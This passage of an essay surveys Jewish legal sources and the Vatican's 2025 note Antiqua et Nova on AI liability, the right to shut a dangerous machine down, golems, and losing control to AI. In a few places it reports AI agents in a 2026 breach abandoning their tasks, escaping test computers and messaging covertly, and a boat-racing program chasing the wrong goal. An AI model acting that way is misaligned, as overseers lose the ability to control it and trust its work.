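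Nevins reaches the same result through the law of agency. A person's agent generally counts as the person, so one man can slaughter the Passover lamb for a whole group (Kiddushin 41b). The rule does not cover wrongdoing. If I send you to steal an ox, you are liable, because you should have obeyed God instead of me. Two rabbis limit this exception (Bava Metzia 10b). Ravina applies it only to agents whom the law binds, and Rav Sama only to agents who could have refused. A courtyard, which can acquire property for its owner, meets neither condition, so the exception does not apply to it. Nevins puts machines in the same class, so a human being remains liable.

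He was writing in 2019 about machines that he described as unable to set their own goals or refuse an order. Rav Sama's condition has since become harder to apply, because developers train current models to turn down some requests, and some of the agents in the July breach abandoned their assigned tasks. It is debatable whether this amounts to free choice, but a courtyard cannot refuse or abandon a task. Ravina's condition is still easy to apply, because no commandment binds a machine.

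Nevins considers which human should be liable, whether the designer, the manufacturer, the seller or the user. He would hold liable whoever was most responsible for the particular act, with some form of shared liability. Sefaria's *AI and Halachah*, a study sheet on the pit, the ox and the fire, raises the same question about self-driving cars.

Jewish law might not hold an owner liable for damage by a machine with a mind of its own. In the Mishnah (Yadayim 4:7), the Sadducees, an ancient Jewish party opposed to the Pharisees, complain that the Pharisees make a man pay for damage by his ox but not by his slaves. They argue that he should be more liable for his slaves, because he has to see that they keep the commandments. The Pharisees reply that slaves have understanding. If the owner had to pay, a slave he had angered could burn a neighbour's grain to ruin him. Maimonides adds that an owner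 cannot guard such a being.

Grossman extends this argument to AGI. A machine that understood its owner's liability could do damage to punish him, so the owner should be exempt. Grossman also finds no technical basis for charging the maker, who has passed the machine on to someone else. But if nobody pays, nobody has a financial incentive to make AI safe, so he sees a powerful case for holding one of them liable anyway. As precedent, he cites some medieval and later authorities who explain liability for certain indirect damage as a penalty the rabbis introduced to deter people from harming each other. He also cites Mendel Shafran, a contemporary Israeli rabbinical judge, who allowed a family to sue a negligent obstetrician in a secular court because otherwise doctors could be as careless as they liked with observant patients.

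One difference weakens the comparison with slaves. Under the Mishnah, a slave who is later freed has to pay for the damage he did (Bava Kamma 8:4), so the owner's exemption only postpones the debt. If an AI's owner were exempt, nobody would later become liable to its victims. Applied together, the rules on oxen and slaves would also let an owner pay less once his machine became clever enough, which is the wrong incentive if clever machines are more dangerous.

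The Israeli rabbis Yosef Sprung and Yisrael Meir Malka exempt the user of today's self-driving cars too. They compare the car to a loaded donkey, which walks by its own will while the driver urges it on, rather than to an ox that a ploughman controls through the yoke. They also argue that road users accept a normal risk of accidents, similar to the tolerance for common risks in Shabbat 129b. Grossman is not sure that freedom from fault is enough to exempt someone. Nahmanides, a thirteenth-century authority, makes a man pay for the harm he does when an extraordinary wind blows him off a roof.

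Nevins admires their analysis but thinks it leaves out the larger problem. He quotes Aharon Lichtenstein, a prominent Israeli Talmudist, who worried late in life that a skilled thief could use indirect, automated means to commit a perfect robbery for which halakhah would not make him pay. Lichtenstein called on leading rabbis to close the gap. The gap remains in at least one recent analysis, an article in Jewish Vues that classes harm by AI as probably indirect, so the owner of ChatGPT would owe nothing even if the chatbot gave away a trade secret worth millions. Another article there, *AI and Bava Kamma*, asks how to classify an AI agent that breaks into the American tax authority's computers on its own, a scenario close to the real attack on Hugging Face.

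### May people shut it down?

Jewish law forbids needless destruction, and destroying another person's AI causes the owner a loss, as Jewish Vues points out. These concerns carry little weight if the machine is about to kill someone. Under the law of the pursuer (Sanhedrin 73a), anyone may stop a person who is chasing another to kill him, by killing the pursuer if necessary. Rav Huna applied this law even to a child too young to be legally responsible (Sanhedrin 72b), so it would apply to a dangerous machine whether or not the machine has intentions or can be blamed for them.

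The rabbis even came to speak of animals and cargo as pursuers. A man takes his donkey on a ferry, the boat starts to sink, and another man pushes the donkey overboard. Rabbah rules that the second man owes nothing, because this was a case of a pursuer from the beginning (Bava Kamma 117b). Maimonides likewise exempts a passenger who throws cargo off an overloaded ship, since the load is like a pursuer. A rescuer who breaks other people's property while chasing a pursuer also does not have to pay for it, because otherwise nobody would attempt a rescue (Sanhedrin 74a). These precedents would protect an engineer who cut off a dangerous system without its owner's permission. But they concern immediate threats, so they would give less protection to someone who destroyed a laboratory's computers because of what its next model might do.

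Applying the law of the pursuer to a runaway AI is again an extension, since Nevins uses it only to limit what armed machines may do to people. He also mentions a dispute about dangerous animals. Rabbi Eliezer would have people kill a wolf or lion on the spot, while Rabbi Akiva requires a trial before twenty-three judges for all dangerous animals except snakes. Akiva's opinion became law, but such a court could hardly act fast enough to deal with software.

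If an AI counted as a person, shutting it down would need a stronger justification. Rabbis have discussed a version of the personhood question since the time of Tzvi Ashkenazi (died 1718), who was Jacob Emden's father and a descendant of Elijah of Chelm. In his responsum 93, which Nevins translates, Ashkenazi asks whether a golem, a man made by means of the Book of Creation, could count towards a minyan, the quorum of ten that Jews need for certain prayers. Only Israelites count, but the Talmud treats anyone who raises an orphan as having given birth to the child, and the works of the righteous are their offspring, so perhaps a golem belongs to its maker's people.

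Ashkenazi decides that an artificial man cannot count toward a minyan. Rabbi Zeira told Rava's silent man to return to his dust, and Ashkenazi reasons that Zeira would not have destroyed something that could complete a minyan. He also argues that the destruction was not murder. Genesis 9:6 condemns whoever sheds "the blood of man by man", and Ashkenazi reads the Hebrew as "man within man", meaning someone who formed inside a mother, as Rava's creature did not.

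Other rabbis disputed both steps. Hayim Yosef David Azulai, also in the eighteenth century, suggested that Zeira may have destroyed the man because he was dangerous, in which case the story has no bearing on the minyan. Grossman notes that two authorities could find no earlier source for the reading about the womb. Emden reached his father's conclusion for a different reason. He argued that the creature had no intelligence and followed gestures like a trained dog, so it was an animal in human form, and killing it was no offence. Gershon Henoch Leiner, a nineteenth-century Hasidic leader, agreed about Rava's imperfect creature but held that a perfectly righteous person could make a fully sentient man, who would count as human "for all matters".

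These opinions have very different consequences for AI. Ashkenazi's requirement of a womb means that destroying a machine could never be murder, however intelligent it was. Leiner's view implies that it could be if the machine were fully sentient, though he was writing about a holy man's creation. Even then, the law of the pursuer would allow people to stop the machine if it threatened lives, just as they may stop a human attacker. Its status would matter most if it was useless or inconvenient, or if people were unsure whether it was dangerous.

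Tzadok of Lublin, another nineteenth-century Hasidic master, drew a general rule from Azulai's suggestion. He held that people should make such a creature only for a particular need and return it to dust immediately afterwards, before it grows too strong for its maker to do so. He even supposed that the two rabbis who made a calf every Friday chose that day because a calf made earlier in the week would have become harmful. Of the older texts Grossman collects, this comes closest to a rule against losing control, but it has little legal weight because Tzadok recorded it in a journal of things revealed to him in dreams.

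### What did the Conservative movement rule?

The Conservative movement's Committee on Jewish Law and Standards adopted Nevins's responsum on 19 June 2019 by eighteen votes to none, with no abstentions. The committee's decisions guide Conservative rabbis, who retain authority to rule for their own communities. Nevins considered whether Jews are responsible for what machines do on their behalf, such as work on the Sabbath; whether engineers should build halakhic principles into autonomous systems and let them decide matters of life and death; and whether a robot could perform a commandment, or count as a person or a Jew.

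The first answer is mostly about the Sabbath. Jews should not ask a smart machine to do forbidden work for them that day, but the ban is of the least strict kind and gives way to illness, human dignity or another religious duty.

To answer the second question, Nevins starts with two travellers in the desert who have enough water for only one (Bava Metzia 62a). Ben Petora would have them share it and die together. Rabbi Akiva lets the owner of the flask drink, because "your life precedes the life of your fellow". But when a local ruler ordered a man to kill someone or die himself, Rava told the man to let himself be killed, asking who says that his blood is redder (Pesahim 25b). Nevins reconciles the two texts with a responsum that Ephraim Oshry wrote in the Kovno ghetto, where Jewish officials had to distribute work permits and did not have enough for everyone. People may save themselves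 even if this puts others at greater risk, but they may not actively kill.

Under this reasoning, a self-driving car should first try to avoid danger to everyone. If it cannot avoid a crash, it should sacrifice property before people. If somebody may die whatever it does, it should protect its own passengers, while slowing down or changing lanes to spare pedestrians as far as it can. J. David Bleich, an Orthodox authority whom Grossman quotes, would let programmers design a car to save the greater number of people, but he too thinks the buyer may insist that the car put his own life first.

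Nevins is much stricter about weapons. Halakhah lets a defender kill a pursuer without warning, but a defender who kills when a lesser injury would have been enough is guilty of bloodshed. Halakhah also demands exceptional caution about evidence before anyone takes a life. He therefore denies machines the authority to choose human targets, or to use lethal force against people without human direction. He would prefer that armies had no autonomous weapons aimed at people, arguing that once they do, humans are unlikely to keep constant control and commanders could escape responsibility for the results. He accepts autonomous systems that attack missiles or malicious software.

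Nevins's second ruling reserves decisions about life and death for human beings. In his reasoning, however, he allows a machine to act without consulting anyone if the delay would endanger life. A car about to crash needs that exception, but a general could claim it too, since an army that waits for human approval may lose soldiers to one that does not. Nevins acknowledges this military disadvantage but does not explain how to keep the exception from spreading from cars to weapons. The exception matters to anyone worried about gradually handing control to machines, because people would mostly give up decisions to save time.

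On the third question, he concludes that a robot may carry a prayer book to someone who cannot walk, but cannot fulfil a commandment itself. He compares it to the elephant or monkey that, in the Talmud, may carry food for a Sabbath ritual as long as a responsible person begins and completes the act (Eruvin 31b). He also denies that a robot is a moral agent. He bases this less on intelligence than on responsibility, guilt, fear and love, which he thinks no machine can feel, and on the soul, which he thinks nobody can manufacture. He does not rely on whether it was born from a mother, a test he calls reductive. Earlier in the responsum, he allows that future machines might qualify as full moral agents, so his later denial is firmer than his argument requires.

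Nevins's responsum addresses loss of control in a footnote. The Talmud explains one of God's names as "I am the one who said to the world: enough", because the new creation kept growing until God stopped it. Moshe Idel linked this idea to Elijah's growing golem, and Nevins, who cites him, adds that the ultimate challenge with AI may be restraining it. Scribe Quarterly (2025) noted that the responsum was already very old by AI standards, but still drew on it to ask what a chatbot would need before it could guide people in Jewish law. One requirement was that the chatbot take responsibility for its own rulings.

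### Will, work and the Orthodox survey

Grossman concludes that the classical sources contain no dogma about whether AGI is possible. Menahem Meiri, a thirteenth-century scholar in Provence, thought that people could produce living creatures by natural means and that this was not sorcery. Asher Weiss, a leading Orthodox authority, finds Meiri's claim incomprehensible because he holds that only God creates from nothing. Grossman defends Meiri's right to his opinion and expects Jewish theology to have little trouble with AGI if someone builds it.

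Grossman also discusses Gersonides, a fourteenth-century philosopher whose theory bears on whether a very intelligent machine would have good aims. Gersonides held that intelligence necessarily includes free choice. He believed that the minds moving the heavenly spheres were also free but always chose the good, because nothing in them inclined them to do otherwise. Human beings, in his view, choose badly because they are also made of matter. On this theory, intelligence without bodily urges would be safe, which contradicts Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Grossman asks whether an AI, which runs on ordinary matter, would be more like a human being or an angel, and says he cannot tell. The boat-racing program had no bodily urges but still pursued the wrong thing, which suggests that training can also cause the kind of bad choices that Gersonides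 attributed to matter.

Grossman considers job losses a less dramatic but perhaps more realistic worry than rebellious machines. His main precedent is a nineteenth-century dispute over machines for baking matzah, the unleavened bread of Passover. Shlomo Kluger opposed them partly because poor people relied on bakery wages to pay for the festival. Yosef Shaul Nathanson replied that printing presses had also put many labourers out of work, and Kluger had perhaps used one for his own books. Another defender argued that the machines made matzah cheaper for the poor, and that charity could help the workers.

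An older dispute concerns merchants from out of town. Joseph ibn Migash, in the twelfth century, would not let local traders keep them out if that raised prices for the public. Nahmanides let the local traders object, but allowed the townspeople to control prices or set up another competitor from among themselves. Grossman offers these cases as a basis for a ruling on AI and employment but does not attempt one. They would help a rabbi weigh workers' wages against cheaper goods, but are less useful for the gradual handover that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because ibn Migash and Nahmanides both assumed the townspeople would still be able to change their minds.

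## How do Jewish thinkers today judge the danger from AI?

Rabbis have written a great deal about AI since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but little of it concerns machines that escape human control. The essay *Rabbinic Discourse on Artificial Intelligence is Upside-Down (Part 1)* lists four questions in ascending order of importance: whether AI can help people study Torah and keep the commandments, whether it has a soul, whether it will take people's jobs, and whether it might go rogue and cause a catastrophe. According to the essay, rabbis write most about the first and almost nothing serious about the last.

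The essay gives two explanations. First, rabbis answer the questions people bring them without first checking for an emergency, and most have not seen AI as one. Second, they have plenty of sources on who may teach Torah, but none on a society that its own technology brings down. The first explanation has been weaker since the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Even before that, some Orthodox writing had begun to address this kind of danger. VINnews' *The Netziv's Warning About ChatGPT and AI's Future* (2026) uses Jacob's preparations for meeting his brother Esau and four hundred armed men as a model for facing existential threats, and calls for audits and containment plans before the threat arrives.

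### Koppel on safety and religion

Moshe Koppel, an Israeli computer scientist whose laboratory, Dicta, builds AI tools for reading rabbinic texts, is one of the few people the essay praises for thinking seriously about AI. In his own long essay for Mosaic in March 2024, he spends little time on takeover. He accepts that a very intelligent AI might destroy humanity out of malice, indifference or a misunderstanding of what its makers want, and that it might escape any limits they set. But he asks that "sci-fi nerds" not dominate the conversation and turns to dangers he finds more realistic. Criminals could get instructions for biological weapons. Lawyers, analysts and programmers could lose their jobs, and even if machines made everybody rich, people without work might lose their sense of purpose.

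Koppel treats the threat to religious life separately, as a gradual handover confined to religious judgement. He expects that AI will before long reliably answer simple questions of halakhah, such as which blessing to say over blueberries, and then the routine questions that any competent rabbi can handle. For delicate personal matters and entirely new problems, he thinks AI will only advise a human authority. He worries that people who consult a machine as an oracle will lose their moral intuition, much as drivers who rely on a navigation app forget how to find their way. Customs that families hand down might also give way to a single standard version.

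He thinks observant Jews have some protection. Study halls already give adults a purpose outside paid work, and the Sabbath takes people off their devices for 25 hours. But he can imagine machines that learn a person's habits and do the forbidden work without being asked. The Sabbath could then become like any other day even though nobody had broken a rule.

Three writers replied in the same magazine. One, the legal scholar Chaim Saiman, argued in *Keeping Kosher in the Age of AI* (2024) that the standard kosher categories will become less useful as computing changes how people make food. Koppel answered his critics in *Will Jewish Tradition Adapt to AI?* (2024), writing that the tradition protects Jews only if it adapts, and that it adapts by trying innovations without knowing in advance which will do harm. Trial and error is a sensible way to settle the rules for motion sensors on the Sabbath,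 because a community can drop a rule that fails, but it would not work for a takeover, after which people might get no second attempt.

### Goldschmidt on judgement

Pinchas Goldschmidt, president of the Conference of European Rabbis, is more worried about people surrendering their judgement. Some Jewish scholars have understood the image of God as the power to choose, while Maimonides and others understood it as intellect. In *The creeping dangers of AI*, Goldschmidt fears that AI damages both, because people type in a moral or intellectual problem and receive a finished answer. He would leave rulings on ambiguous points of Jewish law to humans, however good software becomes at searching the sources. Similarly, the Israeli rabbi Aharon Harel uses AI almost daily but warns against treating it as an authority on Jewish law, according to Amar (2026) in *ChatGPT and the Shulchan Aruch*.

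Goldschmidt nevertheless concludes that humankind does not need to be afraid. He expects work to adjust to AI, as it has to earlier inventions, and quotes Hasidic masters who taught that the world is developing for the good. That teaching reassures only people who believe it. His conclusion is also hard to reconcile with his own warning, because people could give up their judgement through many small decisions that each seem reasonable.

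### Haredi bans

Haredim, the strictly Orthodox, have gone further and tried to keep AI out of their communities. In 2023 the religious court of the Skver Hasidim in New York prohibited its use "in every way and form", as part of an existing ban on unfiltered internet, according to the Californian Jewish newspaper J. A month later, 25 rabbis forbade AI chat even for business, and especially for questions of Torah. Israel365 News' *25 major rabbis rule it's forbidden to use AI* translates their conclusion as "there is no way of making this permissible."

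On 4 January 2026 the elders of four Hasidic dynasties and more than a dozen yeshivas, or Talmudic academies, met in Lakewood, New Jersey, and planned a communal fast against AI. Keene, in *These rabbis are making a case against AI. Will anyone listen?*, interviewed three people who had been there. They were alarmed that text-message services can bring AI to "kosher" phones, which have no web browser, but most of their objections concerned the technology itself. They worried that a man who gets used to a flattering chatbot may find it harder to live with his wife, and that getting a sermon at the push of a button skips the toil that makes Torah study holy. One leader said that when two Jews study together, the divine sparks in them connect, which cannot happen with a machine.

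Israel National News has reported on rules and warnings from three other communities. In February the Gur Hasidim prohibited any dialogue with AI, even to earn a living, and called it "the evil inclination of our generation". Aaron Teitelbaum, who leads one of the two branches of Satmar, said in May that users were "descending directly into hell". The Karlin-Stolin Hasidim are less strict. Their guidelines bar teenagers from using AI on their own but let adults look up specific information they need.

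These rabbis mainly fear a gradual handover within the home and the study hall, and their bans are a rare attempt to refuse it in advance. The bans may fail. Spiriton (2026), in *The Haredim's New, Liberal Friend*, found AI spreading through Haredi society in Israel despite the warnings. In 2012 some 40,000 Haredi men filled a New York baseball stadium to hear rabbis condemn the internet, but the rabbis soon settled for filters, and many Haredim now make their living online. The Lakewood meeting bound only the communities that took part. Byron (2026), in *The Jewish Case Against AI*, reports that other Haredim mocked it and argued that AI has kosher uses.

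Keene calls the meeting perhaps the first at which a group of Jewish denominational leaders made a religious case against AI. The 2019 Conservative ruling had only set limits for autonomous machines. The Orthodox Union, a large American organisation, released an AI app for Torah study in March 2026. Netanel Wiederblank, who teaches Talmud at Yeshiva University, criticised the app and said AI should not resolve rabbinic debates, according to Jewish Insider's *As AI reshapes society, Jewish leaders grapple with what comes next* (2026).

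### Kalman on who decides

A religious ban changes what people use without affecting what companies build. David Zvi Kalman, a historian of Judaism and technology at the Shalom Hartman Institute, had raised this problem in his reply to Koppel, *Jews Aren't Loud Enough about AI* (2024). His main concern is concentrated control. Governments, large corporations and a few powerful individuals make the most important decisions about AI, and they rarely ask rabbis for guidance. Kalman predicted that rabbis would rule on whether a family may have a chatbot imitate a dead grandparent, but ignore whether anyone should sell such a product.

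Kalman considers it idolatrous to treat AI as a god, because it encourages people to trust opaque algorithms and lets developers avoid liability. He prefers to think of AI as a child that grows in power, imitates its parents to a fault, and is owed long-term care. The comparison is awkward for anyone worried about takeover, since parents expect a child to stop obeying them one day.

Mordechai Lightstone, a Chabad rabbi who works with Jews in the technology industry, also warns against making AI an idol. He told J. that AGI will never truly be alive from the Torah's point of view, because only humans have a soul. Andrés Spokoiny, who heads the Jewish Funders Network, sees little practical difference between a carbon body and a silicon one that does the same things. Their disagreement affects how people should treat machines but has little bearing on takeover, because an AI system would not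 need a soul to seize power.

J. also asks how Judaism would respond to a superintelligence. Jewish law survived the Industrial Revolution, but J. is not sure it could cope with a godlike machine. Kalman answers that Judaism needs new values made for AI, but doubts that people can agree on them fast enough to keep up with technology companies.

In April 2026 Kalman attended a private meeting for religious thinkers at Anthropic. Jewish Insider reports that he arrived quite sceptical and left hopeful. That August, on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (2026), he discussed kosher supervision as a model for certifying AI. Kosher agencies inspect factories and license a symbol that shoppers recognise, without government enforcement. But kosher inspectors know which ingredients to look for, whereas Anthropic's audits before release missed the faults behind its later incidents. Kalman himself had pointed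 out in 2024 that Jews agree on the purpose of the Sabbath but not on that of the kosher rules. An AI certificate would need an agreed purpose to mean much.

### Rosen's four camps

Michael Rosen, a lawyer and writer in Israel, thinks an AI takeover is unlikely but takes the possibility more seriously than Koppel does. In *Ancient Wisdom, Modern Tools*, Rosen (2025) sorts opinions on AI by whether people think it acts independently of its makers and whether they think its effects are good or bad. He matches each of the four combinations to a figure from Jewish legend.

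| | AI acts independently | AI only extends its makers |
|---|---|---|
| **Good** | Positive Autonomists, such as Sam Altman: the golem that protects Prague | Positive Automatoners, such as the legal scholar Orly Lobel: the maggid |
| **Bad** | Negative Autonomists, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky: the golem that goes bad | Negative Automatoners, such as Noam Chomsky: the dybbuk |

Two spirits from Jewish tradition fit the view that AI reflects the people who make it, for better or worse. One is the maggid, which inspires a scholar. Joseph Karo, the sixteenth-century author of the standard code of Jewish law, wrote that one visited him at daybreak. The other is the dybbuk, which possesses people and magnifies their faults until a rabbi drives it out.

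Rosen borrows from all four camps. He wants people to build AI eagerly, and he wants developers to remove their own prejudices from it, as a rabbi expels a dybbuk. He prefers voluntary industry standards to government regulation, partly because he distrusts large companies that ask for rules. He also wants a kill switch in case of catastrophe, and cites a proposal for AI chips that regulators could disable remotely.

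The scheme helps separate a dispute about facts from a dispute about values, but its first question treats several different things as one. Rosen describes autonomy as AGI, sentience, awareness or consciousness, although a machine can act without supervision and feel nothing. The scheme also sorts people too neatly into camps. Rosen quotes Altman telling a Senate subcommittee in 2023 about AI's "tremendous possibilities", while The Forward's *How do we prevent the worst-case AI scenario?* quotes him warning Congress that it "can go quite wrong". The table also has no clear place for concentrated control, which can arise without an autonomous or faulty machine.

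Kalman had already said it was debatable whether the golem is a useful stand-in for AI. Rosen's kill switch, like Elijah's in the Chelm legend, may be out of reach when people need it. Disabling chips remotely would help only while the dangerous system ran on chips that regulators could identify. Voluntary standards also look weaker than they did in 2025, since it took the break-ins of 2026 to make OpenAI and Anthropic suspend training.

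### Would religious developers be more careful?

The Forward's 2023 essay proposes changing how AI developers think rather than the rules they work under. It argues that AI scientists who believed in a higher creator would know that they have no right to build something that could wipe out humanity. It draws on Joseph B. Soloveitchik, the twentieth-century Orthodox theologian, who found two kinds of human being in the opening chapters of Genesis. Adam I masters the world through science and technology, while Adam II, whom God places in the garden to tend it, asks why the world exists. In the essay's view, developers are too much like Adam I and too little like Adam II.

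Testing this claim would mean comparing developers' beliefs with the risks they take. The essay makes no such comparison and admits to not knowing what leading AI researchers believe. Koppel, an AI developer steeped in the Talmud, is cautious about oracles in Jewish law, but his learning did not lead him to rank takeover as the foremost danger. Spiritual enthusiasm can also encourage people to build AI. Rosen describes an American inventor, Stephen Thaler, who called his own discovery about machine consciousness a "Neureligion" and expected it to answer humanity's greatest questions.

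Even a humble developer can make a mistake or lose out to a less humble rival. Marcus describes a collective form of restraint in *The Power and Danger of Artificial Intelligence*. As a student at MIT's AI laboratory in 1975, he learned that leading gene-splicing researchers had agreed to hold back their work until they could keep accidental new germs from surviving in the wild. They did not have to agree about God to do this, though faith might make a scientist more willing to join such a pact. That is a more modest and more plausible claim than The Forward's.

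### Does making minds imitate God?

Soloveitchik's Adam I also provides a religious reason to build AI. God creates people in the divine image and tells them to master the earth, so invention can be a form of obedience. Rosen says people are morally obliged to put their God-given creativity into these machines, and Goldschmidt cites Soloveitchik for the view that technological progress is a religious task. Sara Wolkenfeld of Sefaria and Sam Arbesman describe AI more modestly, as a means of repairing the world gradually, with no promise of utopia. Jewish Insider quotes them comparing it to the water that inspired Rabbi Akiva by wearing away a stone drop by drop.

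In April 2026, Joseph Potasnik, a New York rabbi, reminded representatives of Anthropic and OpenAI that in Genesis God forbade the fruit of the tree of knowledge. He warned them that knowledge without guardrails can be very dangerous.

The belief that creativity is the image of God can support arguments for or against AI. *Upside-Down* traces it to Soloveitchik and his ancestor Chaim of Volozhin, who meant intellectual creation above all. If they are right, an engineer who builds a thinking machine may be imitating God, but someone who lets the machine do all their thinking gives up what makes them resemble God. The Lakewood rabbis object to people handing over their thinking in this way.

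Genesis also commands people to master the earth, and they would hardly be masters of a machine they could not direct. Rosen accepts this limit when he insists that tools must remain tools. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether engineers can keep a superintelligence under control. If someone proved that it would always obey, Rosen would have little reason left to hold back from building it. A reader who accepts the warning of Ben Sira's golem would still refuse to build it, because the golem feared what people would say about makers who succeeded.

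## What did the Vatican say in 2025?

Unlike Judaism, the Catholic Church has offices that teach on behalf of the whole community. On 28 January 2025, two of them, the Vatican departments for doctrine and for culture and education, published *Antiqua et Nova*, a joint note on how AI relates to human intelligence. Pope Francis had approved the text on 14 January. The note has 117 numbered paragraphs. Its Latin title, "old and new", comes from a saying of Jesus about a householder who brings both out of his store.

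The departments wrote mainly for people who pass on the faith, such as parents, teachers, pastors and bishops, though they hoped for a wider audience (par. 5). The doctrine department has often used its notes to correct errors, but *AI and the Vatican*, an essay on the document, observes that this one has a different purpose. Most of the document is guidance on how to think about AI, with a few outright prohibitions. For example, doctors must never leave decisions about a patient's treatment to a machine (par. 74).

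### Five years of preparation

Thomas Banchoff, who directs a centre on religion and world affairs at Georgetown University, writes in Commonweal, a Catholic magazine, that Pope Pius XII first brought technology into Church teaching in 1953. He says later popes occasionally warned about technocracy but did not examine the digital age systematically.

The Vatican's work on AI ethics became public in February 2020 with a short declaration, the *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020). Digital Watch's *Call for AI Ethics signed in Vatican* lists the first signatories: the Pontifical Academy for Life (which advises the pope on bioethics), Microsoft, IBM, the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization and the Italian government. Leaders of other religions signed later. The declaration has six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy.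 The signatories called this approach "algor-ethics", meaning that designers should build ethics into an algorithm from the start.

The signatories also wanted technology to support people rather than gradually replace them, a concern close to the fear that people will gradually hand over control to machines. But none of the six principles requires that people be able to stop a system. The Rome Call website now words the third principle more strongly, saying that someone must always take responsibility for what a machine does. Fortune (2020) expected critics to find the declaration vague and unenforceable. It also noted that Facebook, Google and Amazon had not signed, and that Microsoft and IBM belonged to an industry group that some critics accused of weakening government regulation.

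Francis asked for more in his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024, *Artificial Intelligence and Peace*, which urged states to adopt a binding international treaty on the development and use of AI (Francis, 2023, section 8). He also warned that people who try to overcome every limit through technology "risk losing control over ourselves" and may end up in a "technological dictatorship" (section 4). He was writing about human pride, which he feared would lead to extreme inequality, with knowledge and wealth in a few hands, though out of context the warning could be read as being about machines seizing power. In the same section he assumed that humans would continue to determine the purpose of what machines do.

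He sounded less sure of that in June 2024, when he became the first pope to address the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, as the Associated Press' *Pope Francis becomes the first pontiff to address the Group of Seven* (2024) reported. He read out only part of his speech, according to *World needs urgent political action to guide AI, pope tells G7*, from the American bishops' conference (USCCB), but the full text went into the official record. In that text, *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia* (2024), Francis compared AI with a knife. Unlike a knife, which is controlled by whoever holds it, AI can adapt to its task and, if designed to, make its own choices about how to reach the goal. He concluded that advanced AI would "not be fully under the control of either the users or the programmers". He also expected that programs would soon communicate directly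 with each other to improve their performance. He did not predict an attack, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face two years later communicated in this way on their unauthorised message board.

Francis's remedy rests on a distinction between a machine's technical choice, which follows fixed criteria or statistics, and a human decision, which takes practical wisdom. He wanted every decision left to people, even dramatic and urgent ones. He gave the example of software that predicts whether a prisoner will offend again, which can end up determining whether a judge sends him home. Nevins, in the Conservative responsum, lets a machine act alone if a delay would endanger life. Francis seems to rule this out, unless a car's emergency braking counts as a technical choice within a decision that people have already made. He was explicit that states should ban lethal autonomous weapons, because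 no machine should ever choose to kill a human being.

On the day he approved the note, Francis also signed a message to the World Economic Forum in Davos. In *Message of the Holy Father to the Executive President*, Francis (2025) writes, in nearly the same words as paragraph 3 of the note, that AI can make some choices autonomously and find answers its programmers did not foresee, which raises fundamental questions about human safety.

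### Why people stay responsible

The Vatican begins its argument by distinguishing two meanings of "intelligence". Human intelligence belongs to the whole person, while in AI the word refers to performing functions, on the assumption that engineers can break the mind's work into steps for a machine to copy (par. 10). The Turing test therefore measures only how well a machine does certain intellectual tasks, and leaves out most of what people experience (par. 11).

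The departments then describe what they think the test misses. Following the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, they hold that body and soul form a single nature, so people come to know the world through their bodies (pars. 16-17). The departments also say that people learn with and from others (par. 18), and that the human mind seeks truth, not merely useful answers, in a search that leads finally to God (pars. 21-23). They add that a person can learn a great deal from an illness, a reconciliation or a sunset, and that no device working only with data can match this (par. 33).

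An AI system has no body and works within a logical and mathematical framework (par. 31). It can perform tasks but cannot think, except in the sense of calculating (par. 12 and a footnote). According to another footnote, even a future AGI that seemed truly intelligent would only be performing functions. The departments conclude that AI is a product of human intelligence, not an artificial form of it (par. 35).

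This leads to their main practical conclusion, that only a human being can be a moral agent, because only a human being acts freely, follows a conscience and accepts the consequences (par. 39). A machine cannot bear the blame, so people must bear it at every stage, from those who design and manage a system to those who use it (pars. 44 and 46). A user who acts on a machine's answer is responsible for the power he has delegated to it. The departments admit that this is hard to apply, because nobody can easily trace how a deep neural network reached its result.

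A reader could accept that people are responsible for their machines without accepting the theory of body and soul. Nevins also held people liable for their machines, based on the law of agency. But Elijah of Chelm was responsible for his golem and still could not reach its forehead to stop it. Similarly, the Vatican's argument identifies who must answer for a runaway system, which gives its makers a reason to be careful, but it does not show that anyone could stop one.

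A machine's lack of understanding, in the Vatican's sense, does not rule out a takeover. The Vatican departments never claim that a machine is safe because it lacks a soul. Omohundro's chess robot understands nothing in this sense, but to take over it would only need to perform its functions very well.

### Which passages concern loss of control?

Paragraph 45 comes closest to discussing loss of control in general. The departments write that AI systems ultimately pursue goals humans have given them, but that the human ability to control these systems "may effectively diminish" as they become better at learning independently. The departments ask how to ensure that AI works for the good of people and not against them, which is the alignment problem. They do not say whether people would lose control through a takeover or a gradual handover.

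The departments' claim about goals now looks too confident, given OpenAI's boat-racing program and the agents that dropped their assigned tasks in the July breach. They also ask for algorithms that are trustworthy, secure, robust and transparent, and for regulation that keeps companies accountable (par. 46). They do not discuss how engineers could meet these standards, or what should happen if they cannot.

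The departments mention AGI and superintelligence by name and report that some people worry such developments could "one day eclipse the human person" (par. 9). A footnote connects this worry with transhumanists, who want technology to free people from their biological limits, and posthumanists, who expect it to change people until they are no longer truly human. The departments object that both groups treat the body as an obstacle. Here they worry that people might remake or abandon human nature, which is a different concern from the three forms of lost control. They call AGI hypothetical (par. 104), make no forecast about it, and give no opinion on whether anyone should build it.

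The phrase "existential risk" appears in the section on war. The departments argue that autonomous weapons make it easier to go to war and could multiply beyond human oversight and set off an arms race (par. 99). This is a gradual handover on the battlefield, like the one described in a warning by Noreen Herzfeld, who co-edited a book the departments recommend. The departments repeat Francis's call to prohibit such weapons (par. 100). They say it is a small step from machines that kill precisely to machines that destroy on a large scale, and that some AI researchers therefore fear for the survival of whole regions or of humanity. They write that this danger "demands serious attention" (par. 101).

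This passage comes closest in the note to describing a takeover, because the machines themselves would do the harm. But the departments treat the danger as one of weapons and compare it with older means of mass destruction. They never discuss an AI takeover as such, though many researchers who speak of existential risk have one in mind. The botnet that worries Amodei, for example, would need no weapons.

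The departments say that the "theoretical risks" of AI deserve attention, but that possible misuse by malicious people is a more urgent concern, and they cite historical atrocities as evidence (par. 102). That ranking was reasonable in January 2025. Since the July breach, the risk of AI agents escaping their test computers is no longer theoretical, although nothing the agents did was comparable to the crimes the departments had in mind.

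Gradual handover gets much more space. The departments observe that humanity is "increasingly ceding control" of the world's resources to machines (par. 104), but they say no more about it there. Their examples come from ordinary life:

- Students who rely on AI may lose the ability to do some things for themselves (par. 81).
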